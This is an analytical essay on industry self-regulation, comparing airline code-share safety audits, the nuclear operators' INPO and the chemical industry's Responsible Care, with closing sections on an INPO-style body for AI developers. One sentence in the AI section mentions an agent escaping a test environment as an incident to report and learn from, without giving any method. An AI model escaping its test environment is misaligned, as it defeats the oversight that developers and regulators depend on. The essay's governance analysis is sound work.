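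In April 1999, an internal Korean Air report raising safety concerns became public. On Wednesday the 14th, Delta defended the partnership, saying it would not code-share with an airline it believed unsafe. The next day, a Korean Air cargo jet crashed in Shanghai. Delta first repeated its statement, then suspended the partnership on Friday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Delta Suspends Pact With Korean Air*. Air Canada and Air France also suspended their code-shares, as Aviation Week's *CODE-SHARE SUSPENDED* reported.

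Delta had a warning before the crash, but an airline that suspends a partnership loses revenue, and customers may ask why it sold the earlier tickets. An airline may therefore stay until an accident forces it to leave, even if it could leave at any time.

The suspensions did not bring quick results. In December 1999 a Korean Air 747 freighter crashed just after take-off from London Stansted, killing its four crew. The following month the airline hired David Greenberg, a former head of flight operations at Delta, to run its flight operations and safety. *KAL to be inspected- again*, a Korea Times article reposted by SeoulMan (2000), described him as the airline's first foreign executive. Greenberg told the journalist Nicholas Ionides that the airline had analysed its problems well, but "very little implementation had taken place" before he arrived.

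Greenberg worked for Korean Air, so he had authority a visiting Delta auditor would have lacked. The airline adopted some US standards, including limits on crews' working hours, and hired Boeing and Airbus to provide simulator training. It also trained junior pilots to speak up when they saw a problem. ABC News' *Korean Air upgrades service, image* gives the company's estimate that it spent $5.4 billion over ten years on safety, new aircraft, technology and its corporate culture. The airline would have spent much of that on renewing its fleet anyway.

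Korean Air had a strong commercial reason to win its partners back. In June 2000, while the code-shares were still suspended, it joined Delta, Air France and Aeroméxico in founding the SkyTeam alliance. Delta and Air France then inspected Korean Air's safety standards before deciding whether to resume the code-shares, according to FlightGlobal. In February 2002 they announced that they would. Delta said that Korean Air fully complied with international safety standards, in a statement reposted by the forum user doc (2002) as *DL & AF to Restore Code-Sharing Arrangement With Korean Air*. Those standards are a minimum, so Delta was not claiming that Korean Air was as safe as Delta.

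Korean Air had no fatal accident in the two decades after Stansted. It appears to have lost one aircraft between 2000 and 2024, an Airbus that overran a runway at Cebu in the Philippines in 2022 without killing anyone. If it kept operating roughly 400 flights a day, as it did in the early 2000s, it made about 3.65 million flights over those 25 years. Boeing's figures for 1989 to 1998 show 2.2 aircraft destroyed per million departures in Asia outside China. At that rate, Korean Air would have lost about eight aircraft, and the chance of losing one or none would have been about 0.3%, so luck is a poor explanation for its record.

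But flying became safer everywhere. GAO gives a worldwide rate of 0.78 for Western-built jets in 2004. At that rate, an average airline would have expected about three losses over the same period, with roughly a one in four chance of having at most one. Korean Air clearly improved on its old record, but these figures can't show that it became safer than the average airline.

### Partners, governments and management

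Several groups pressed Korean Air to change at the same time, so its recovery can't show how much the partners achieved alone. The South Korean government pushed for new management in 1999, and Cho Yang-ho became chairman as a result. ABC News describes him as determined to put safety first. Management had to approve the training, pay for it and give Greenberg his authority.

The FAA could also block code-sharing, independently of Delta. In July 2001 Korean Air hoped to resume code-sharing with Delta that September, but warned that a lower US safety rating for South Korea could prevent it, according to a wire story reposted as *Korean Air says FAA downgrade threat to code share*. The FAA lowered the rating in August and restored it in December, two months before the partners announced that they would resume code-sharing. The rating measured how well South Korea's government supervised its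 airlines, so Korean Air could not have removed this obstacle by passing Delta's inspection.

The partners' most distinctive contribution was probably to make a valuable commercial benefit depend on an inspection. This gave management a reason to finish the work and a test of whether it was finished. But Greenberg arrived nine months after Delta suspended the code-share, which suggests that losing it was not enough to make the airline act quickly.

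In a popular explanation, the writer Malcolm Gladwell gives more weight to national culture, arguing that Korean co-pilots were too deferential to correct their captains. The Stansted crash gives this some support, because the co-pilot did not challenge the captain as the aircraft rolled too far, even though his own instruments were working. At Guam, US investigators found that the crew had failed to monitor and challenge the captain, but they also cited his fatigue, Korean Air's inadequate training and the FAA's decision to restrict a low-altitude warning system at the airport.

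Deference to captains is not specific to Korea either. At Tenerife in 1977, a Dutch captain dismissed his flight engineer's doubt about whether the runway was clear, and the resulting collision killed 583 people. In the early 1980s, American airlines began training crews to question captains. Deference in the cockpit was dangerous, but Korean Air could change it through training without waiting for the national culture to change.

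### The American audit requirement

The US military acted before the civil authorities did. It spent about $1.2 billion a year on air transport, and US airlines had begun offering it seats on their foreign partners' flights. In August 1999, six airlines agreed with the military to assess those partners' safety. On 29 February 2000, the Department of Transportation issued guidelines for all US airlines with foreign code-share partners, according to the FAA.

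The Department of Transportation's *Codeshare Safety Program Guidelines* (2015) require a US airline to audit a foreign partner before it puts its code on the partner's flights, and at least every 24 months after that. Auditors check the partner against the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN body. The partner must correct every shortfall before the US airline's safety director signs a statement of compliance. The FAA reviews the audit and advises the department, which decides whether to authorise the code-share. Between audits, the US airline watches for signs of trouble such as accidents, financial problems and the departure of key staff.

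The requirement also makes it easier for each US airline to be strict. If Delta alone demanded an audit, a foreign airline could sell its seats through United instead, just as an AI developer could switch to a less demanding cloud company. The guidelines require United to ask for an audit too. An official at one US airline told GAO that, without the programme, US airlines might not audit their foreign partners at all.

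GAO reviewed the first years of the audits and estimated, from a sample of 149 reports, that auditors had recorded about 2,047 findings, meaning failures to meet a standard. For 68% of these, the records did not fully show that the partner had fixed the problem. Some partners may have fixed problems without documenting it, but the FAA had little way to tell. Its staff spent two to four hours on each report and normally only spot-checked the corrections. In one case, auditors found dozens of faults, then found many of them again two years later.

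The airlines were also checking companies whose flights they wanted to sell. One US airline hired a contractor, and more than half of the contractor's audits that GAO sampled found nothing wrong, compared with about a quarter of all audits. An FAA official questioned this, but the FAA did not object to the partnerships. Airlines separated their safety staff from their marketing staff to limit commercial pressure. The FAA thought that fear of liability gave airlines another reason to audit carefully.

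From February 2000 to September 2004 the department authorised or renewed code-shares 270 times and suspended none because of a known safety concern. The requirement still led US airlines to drop some plans because they expected the FAA to object, and led some foreign airlines to rewrite manuals and reorganise their programmes to become acceptable partners. An audit before the first flight can produce such changes without a public refusal. GAO later recorded that in December 2006 the department clarified how airlines should document that a partner had resolved each finding.

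### One audit for many partners

An airline with many partners could face a separate audit from each one. In 1999 Air China had code-shares with four US airlines, and the inspector general argued that they should not all have to audit it. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, created a shared alternative, the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA). The FAA accepted IOSA in 2004 as a way to meet the American guidelines.

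1. The airline prepares against a common checklist, which combines ICAO's standards with industry practice.
2. Auditors examine its documents and watch its operations. Accredited outside firms carried out all the audits at first, but ARGUS PROS's *PROS Support Program White Paper* (2024) explains that IATA itself has been taking over renewals since 2023.
3. The auditors record each failure to meet a standard as a finding, unless the airline fixes it fully and permanently while they are still there.
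4. The airline submits a plan to correct the findings. The auditors check the work and record what it did, who accepted it and when.
5. IATA adds the airline to a public registry once the airline has resolved every finding.
6. The airline renews its registration every two years. A first audit covers the standard checklist, while IATA adapts the scope of later ones to the airline's particular risks, according to ASQS, a software company.

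Sharing saves more work as the network grows. If 20 airlines all code-shared with one another and each audited its 19 partners, they would need 380 audits per cycle, but a shared system would need only 20. Real networks are sparser. In May 2005 eight US airlines had 108 arrangements with 85 foreign airlines, so sharing would have saved them 23 audits per cycle. One audit of Korean Air, by then a partner of Continental, Delta and Northwest, could have replaced three. IATA claims that IOSA has saved more than 6,400 audits worldwide.

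The audited airline pays for an IOSA audit, which cost about $50,000 to $70,000 in 2005, and owns the report. To read it, a partner must ask through IATA and the audited airline must agree, according to the reference article *IATA Operational Safety Audit*. An airline can therefore keep embarrassing details private, although a partner can refuse to code-share until it sees them.

Relying on one audit also means a fault it misses can mislead every partner. One US airline told GAO that it preferred to keep inspecting its partners in person. The FAA provides some protection by reviewing every code-share audit that IATA conducts and auditing IATA itself, as an FAA manager explained in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. IATA's independence matters because its members are airlines, and AI developers would face the same difficulty if their planned authority qualified auditors.

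IATA requires its members to be on the IOSA registry, which now lists more than 450 airlines. Many airlines also require their code-share partners to be registered, according to AirlineRatings' *Understanding IOSA*. An unregistered airline can keep flying, but it may lose access to other airlines' customers.

### Accident rates of registered and unregistered airlines

In 2025, registered airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights and unregistered ones had 2.55, according to IATA (2026). ASQS reported 2024 rates of 0.92 and 1.70. These figures include non-fatal accidents, so they are a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe.

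The 2025 rates are based on 51 accidents, 30 of them at registered airlines. If accidents are treated as independent random events, the 95% intervals are about 0.7 to 1.4 for registered airlines and 1.6 to 3.9 for unregistered ones. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two groups, though the size of that difference is uncertain.

IATA presents the lower rates as evidence that frameworks such as IOSA are effective. But airlines that register may have been safer to begin with, because those that expect to fail may never apply. Officials at US airlines also told GAO that the audit could be too expensive or impractical for small carriers. Large airlines are more likely to have newer aircraft and bigger training departments, and to use well-equipped airports.

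An invented example shows how much this selection could matter. Suppose safer airlines have 0.8 accidents per million flights, riskier ones have 3, and the audit changes neither rate.

| | Flights by safer airlines | Flights by riskier airlines | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.02 |
| Unregistered | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.56 |

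The gap nearly matches the real one in 2025, even though the audit in the example prevents no accidents. The real audit probably prevents some, because airlines must correct the faults it finds, but the published rates can't show how many.

Researchers could learn more about whether the audit makes airlines safer by following the same airlines before and after registration and comparing them with similar airlines that did not register. IATA's membership rule could help because it made some airlines register that might not have chosen to. Even this comparison could understate the effect if airlines fixed their worst problems while preparing for the first audit. Registration can still help an airline identify a safer partner, even if the audit did not make that partner safer.

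## Industry bodies with and without sanctions: nuclear operators and chemical makers

Delta could stop selling Korean Air's tickets, but a US nuclear operator has no similar way to put pressure on a careless competitor. An accident at one plant can still turn the public and the government against all operators, so in 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Ten years later the main US chemical companies, which shared a bad reputation, adopted a common code called Responsible Care and left each company to judge its own compliance.

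### Why the operators founded INPO

In March 1979 human error, faulty equipment and design problems led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, counts about 400 reactor-years without a major event before the accident and 100 cancelled plants after it. Slower growth in electricity demand also contributed to the cancellations, but operators that had done nothing wrong could still see how much another company's accident might cost them.

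According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*, nuclear operators incorporated the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident had published its final report. In *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*, Zack Pate, INPO's president in the 1980s, quotes the commission's conclusion that obeying government rules is not enough to guarantee safety, and that the industry must also set and enforce its own standards.

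Liability law gave the operators another reason to cooperate. The Price-Anderson Act makes them share accident costs that exceed the responsible operator's own insurance. Devanney's blog post *Why is INPO far more effective than*, which is hostile to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), argues that Three Mile Island made operators realise they were insuring one another. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) points out that operators pay essentially flat rates under the Act, so a careful operator pays as much as a careless one. Shared liability gave each company a reason to want the others inspected, but little reason to spend more on its own plant.

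### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO describes its method in its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. The method starts from common performance objectives, which INPO writes with its members, in 15 areas including maintenance and radiation protection. These objectives often go further than the law. INPO teams compare each plant with the best practice in the industry, whereas NRC inspectors check whether it meets federal rules.

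INPO visits each plant about every two years, alternating full reviews with smaller visits. Full reviews have used teams of roughly 18 to 25 people, including staff from other operators. The team watches the plant at work and its control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. INPO expected operators to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. A maintenance manager from another plant knows where people take shortcuts and can bring good ideas home. But reviewers also have a reason to be lenient, because staff from the plant they review may later review theirs. AI developers that test each other's models have the same incentive.

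INPO gives the plant a score from 1 to 5, and the team presents its results to the company's chief executive in person, often adding concerns too subjective for the written report. Members must keep the reports confidential so that staff can speak frankly about their own mistakes. The chief executives also meet at an annual conference, where in INPO's earlier years its president showed them how each company's plants had scored. King and Lenox's 2000 study of the chemical industry, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, observes that such comparisons embarrass a lagging company even when made in private.

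If embarrassment fails, INPO can take its complaint to the company's board and eventually suspend its membership. It also sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer the operators own together. The scores aren't public, but a poor one can raise a company's premiums. If INPO discovers a breach of federal rules that an operator has not reported, it must make sure the NRC hears about it.

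INPO membership is voluntary, but Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's inspectors knew that Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two reactors, was in trouble more than two years before the NRC shut it down. Pate later described this history in a letter to the directors of the plant's operator, the Philadelphia Electric Company. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988). The table combines Pate's account with later events.

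| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and warns the company's two most senior executives |
| December 1985 | INPO finds standards "unacceptably low" and rates the plant 5, the lowest category |
| June 1986 | The NRC criticises the plant's management in a report and a letter to the chief executive |
| October 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and rates the plant 4 |
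| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders both reactors to shut down |
| September 1987 | INPO rates the plant 5 again |
| 11 January 1988 | Pate writes to the directors |
| 3 February 1988 | Austin resigns |
| April 1988 | The company gives the NRC a fuller recovery plan, with a reorganisation and new managers |

The shutdown began with a tip from six engineers from General Electric, whom the company had hired in late 1986 to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented the engineers, who reported the operators' conduct to the company's managers and, when nothing improved, to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency ordered the shutdown because operators had been inattentive and managers had failed to find and correct the problem.

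Even after that, in December 1987, the company at first refused to let INPO read the interviews from an internal investigation. It agreed only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. In the interviews, witnesses had described operators playing video games and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

King and Lenox write that INPO twice revealed its assessments to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. If they mean Peach Bottom, Pate's chronology doesn't support them, because he asked for his letter to go to the NRC more than nine months after the shutdown order. INPO had correctly diagnosed the problem at Peach Bottom, but its repeated private warnings had led to plans and reorganisations without changing how the operators behaved.

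The insurer, NEIL, did not solve the problem either. It had required the company to share INPO's evaluations since November 1984, so it presumably knew about the first five. Pate mentions no action by NEIL before the shutdown.

INPO was more influential in the management changes that followed. At the request of the company's chief executive, it formed a five-person industry panel to advise on the recovery. The company blamed the plant's staff, but Pate told its directors in a letter that the problem started at headquarters, where nobody appeared to have been held accountable. He called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He also asked the company to send the letter to NEIL (the plant's insurer), the NRC (its regulator) and the plant's co-owners.

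When Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January, he wrote that it raised no new substantive issues. He resigned five days later, after what Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group, calls an "unusually critical report". The timing suggests that INPO contributed to his departure, but others were pressing the company too. The NRC's chairman had reprimanded the company's executives in September 1987 and told them the plant would not restart soon, according to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). The closed reactors were also expensive, and papers from the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) record objections to charging customers for the replacement electricity.

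By late January the company had already hired 29 people from outside, 12 of them as managers or supervisors, and had put a veteran of the Navy's nuclear programme in charge of the plant. According to a later NRC assessment, the full recovery plan came only after "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations". INPO made it harder for headquarters to avoid blame, but only the NRC could keep the reactors closed until the company acted.

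### What the safety record can show

INPO reports that unplanned and extended shutdowns have become much less frequent over the past decade, that safety systems are more reliable, and that far fewer plants receive low ratings. But INPO is judging an industry it is supposed to improve, and it assigns the ratings itself. Output figures are more independent. US reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Output measures reliability more than safety, but a plant that rarely shuts down unexpectedly also relies less often on its emergency systems.

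The largest gain came in the 1990s, when INPO was already more than ten years old. By then the NRC had also tightened its rules, owners had closed some weak plants, and competition in electricity markets had begun to reward plants that ran without interruption. According to Camacho, researchers at MIT modelled INPO's effect in a 1998 study and found that it led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so researchers have no American non-members to compare them with.

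Even narrower improvements are hard to attribute to INPO. By 2003 generator problems were causing around five emergency reactor shutdowns a year, up from an average of two. INPO and its members began special reviews of generators in 2004 and suspended the reviews once performance improved. The reviews may have worked, but some improvement was likely anyway, because a more ordinary period often follows an unusually bad one.

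People also disagree about how much INPO's success depends on the NRC. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail and called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", meaning that operators listened to INPO because the NRC could punish them. Devanney credits insurance and shared liability instead. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh's remark is compatible with Rees's view, because INPO may find more problems while the NRC provides the strongest reason to fix them. This is roughly what happened at Peach Bottom.

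### A chemical code without inspectors

Chemical makers also adopted their programme after a disaster, the 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Industry polls found that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider unsafe.

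In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain practices but set no specific targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. A company could meet this requirement by redesigning a chemical process or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

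Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had not expelled any by the time of King and Lenox's study. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can penalise one another.

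### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions data that US factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned roughly a third of the plants.

King and Lenox divided the pounds of each chemical released by the smallest accidental spill that a company must report, so that a pound of arsenic would count for more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol. A plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 10,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol would score 10 + 2 = 12.

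They then estimated what a plant of the same size in the same part of the industry would emit that year. If the estimate for this plant were 9, the plant would be 3 points dirtier than expected. For each company, they averaged the plants' standardised scores, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

Members started out dirtier than non-members of similar size and type, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that compared each company with itself over time, to remove the effect of lasting differences between companies. The gap was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. This test could estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left, and most did neither. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care made its members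 improve faster, and weaker reason to think it slowed them down.

The chemical industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Companies outside Responsible Care improved at least as fast as members, so the decline does not by itself show that the program worked. INPO's supporters have to rely on this kind of before-and-after evidence, because INPO has no non-members to compare with.

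Responsible Care may have helped members and non-members alike. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate its benefits. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The study measured routine pollution, so the programme could also have prevented accidents without affecting the result.

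### Why poor performers join

A voluntary body suffers from adverse selection when the companies most eager to join are those with the most to hide. Membership makes them look careful, and if outsiders cannot tell them from companies that are careful, the careful ones lose the benefit of being so. Moral hazard occurs when a company makes less effort after joining because membership protects it from criticism. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses both problems, along with free riding by companies that benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

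King and Lenox's finding that members were dirtier is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it seems. The trade association dates back to 1872 and required all its existing members to adopt Responsible Care, so most of the companies in the programme in 1990 had joined a trade association rather than a safety scheme. King and Lenox found little sign that later joiners were dirtier than existing members, and no sign that clean companies were leaving. Poor performers may also join because they want help.

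Invented figures show how inspection and expulsion change a careless company's decision. Suppose the company can pretend to follow a code for $1 million a year in paperwork, or actually follow it for $15 million. If membership only improves the company's reputation, it is worth $10 million and expulsion costs $20 million. If membership also brings cheaper insurance, it is worth $30 million and expulsion costs $60 million. Inspectors, where there are any, catch a pretender half the time. The table gives the company's expected gain over staying outside, in millions of dollars.

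| Arrangement | Pretend | Comply | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation only, no inspection | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 15 = −5 | Join and pretend |
| Reputation only, with inspection and expulsion | 9 − 10 = −1 | −5 | Stay out |
| Insurance benefit, no inspection | 30 − 1 = 29 | 30 − 15 = 15 | Join and pretend |
| Insurance benefit, with inspection and expulsion | 29 − 30 = −1 | 15 | Join and comply |

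In the second row, inspection makes membership a reliable signal, but the careless company stays out and remains as dangerous as before. It improves only in the last row, where it needs the benefits of membership and cannot keep them by pretending to comply. INPO comes close to the last row, while early Responsible Care resembled the first.

The chemical industry later added outside checks. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme was mandatory and required third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report to support his claim that his study with Lenox helped bring about reform. He also argues that effective programmes need impartial checks and pressure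 from regulators or campaign groups.

King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so their results don't apply to the reformed programme. To measure the effect of outside checks, researchers would need to compare plants that received them early with similar plants that received them late. They would also need emissions data from a source other than the inspectors, since a plant can pass an audit of its management system and still pollute as much as before.

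### An INPO for AI

The 2025 survey *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds that researchers are fairly optimistic about adapting nuclear safety rules to AI. Some want developers to show that their risks stay below set limits, and others want to copy the nuclear industry's incident reporting or its liability and insurance rules.

Trout makes a detailed case for insurance. He argues that AI developers compete too hard to give distant risks enough weight, and that an "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the whole industry. Managers who expect to move on within a few years may ignore a rare catastrophe, but a higher premium costs them money now. Insurers also have experience planning for rare losses. European rules require them to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the next year.

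But Trout concedes that insurers face short-term pressures of their own. An insurer's staff may want to sell policies this year and leave the losses to their successors. NEIL has INPO's detailed evaluations of each plant, and an insurer of AI developers would need comparable evidence to know which premiums to raise. Insurance would therefore not remove the need for a common evaluation standard.

Competition is a larger obstacle in AI than it was for INPO. In 1979 most US utilities had a local monopoly and lost little by helping a distant utility run its reactor better. Some utilities have since begun to compete, and INPO still works. It forbids members to use its information for competitive advantage. However, an OpenAI engineer on loan to inspect Google could quickly learn something commercially valuable and would find it hard to forget. An AI equivalent of INPO could use its methods but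 with inspectors who do not work for a rival.

Reactors also change slowly, so a standard based on last year's best practice is still useful, whereas a test for AI models can become obsolete within months as new models are released. INPO's system for learning from accidents may therefore transfer to AI better than its ratings would. Members report important events within days or weeks. INPO analyses them and can make its recommendations mandatory for every member, and its teams later check whether each plant has followed them. Pate complained that operators at Peach Bottom who mishandled control rods in March 1986 had not been trained on similar errors at other plants. AI developers could treat an agent's escape from a test environment in the same way, without first agreeing on a capability threshold.

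A body like INPO would cost far more than today's arrangements, but leading AI developers could easily afford the difference. INPO has about 375 staff and an operating budget of about $110 million, which comes mostly from members' dues and is more than 30 times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue.

They could not play the NRC's role themselves. If an AI developer ignored a private warning, as Philadelphia Electric did, no American regulator would have a comparable routine power to keep it closed. Peach Bottom is also relevant to the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. The General Electric engineers there had daily access to the control room, but their reports to management changed nothing. Evaluators inside an AI company may therefore need a protected way to reach a government body as well as the public.

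*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, is more pessimistic about industry control. It compares four scenarios and rates self-regulation the weakest, because some safeguards need a trusted outsider to certify them. The low rating is partly due to how the paper defines self-regulation, which excludes schemes with independent auditors or accredited laboratories. Its argument is a good one against copying early Responsible Care, but applies much less to an AI body with INPO's inspections and a regulator behind it.

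New reactor companies may be a better guide than the old utilities to how AI developers would behave. Many have founders from Silicon Valley and have never run a reactor. In April 2026 Camacho reported that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo, which has support from Altman, hoped to join, while Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. Many of the newcomers have only designs so far, and INPO says it is in contact with most of the leading ones. The NRC meanwhile plans fewer inspections, partly because Nieh considers the industry's safety culture strong. If some newcomers open plants without joining, researchers will finally be able to compare INPO's members with American non-members, though they will have to allow for the differences between old and new reactors.
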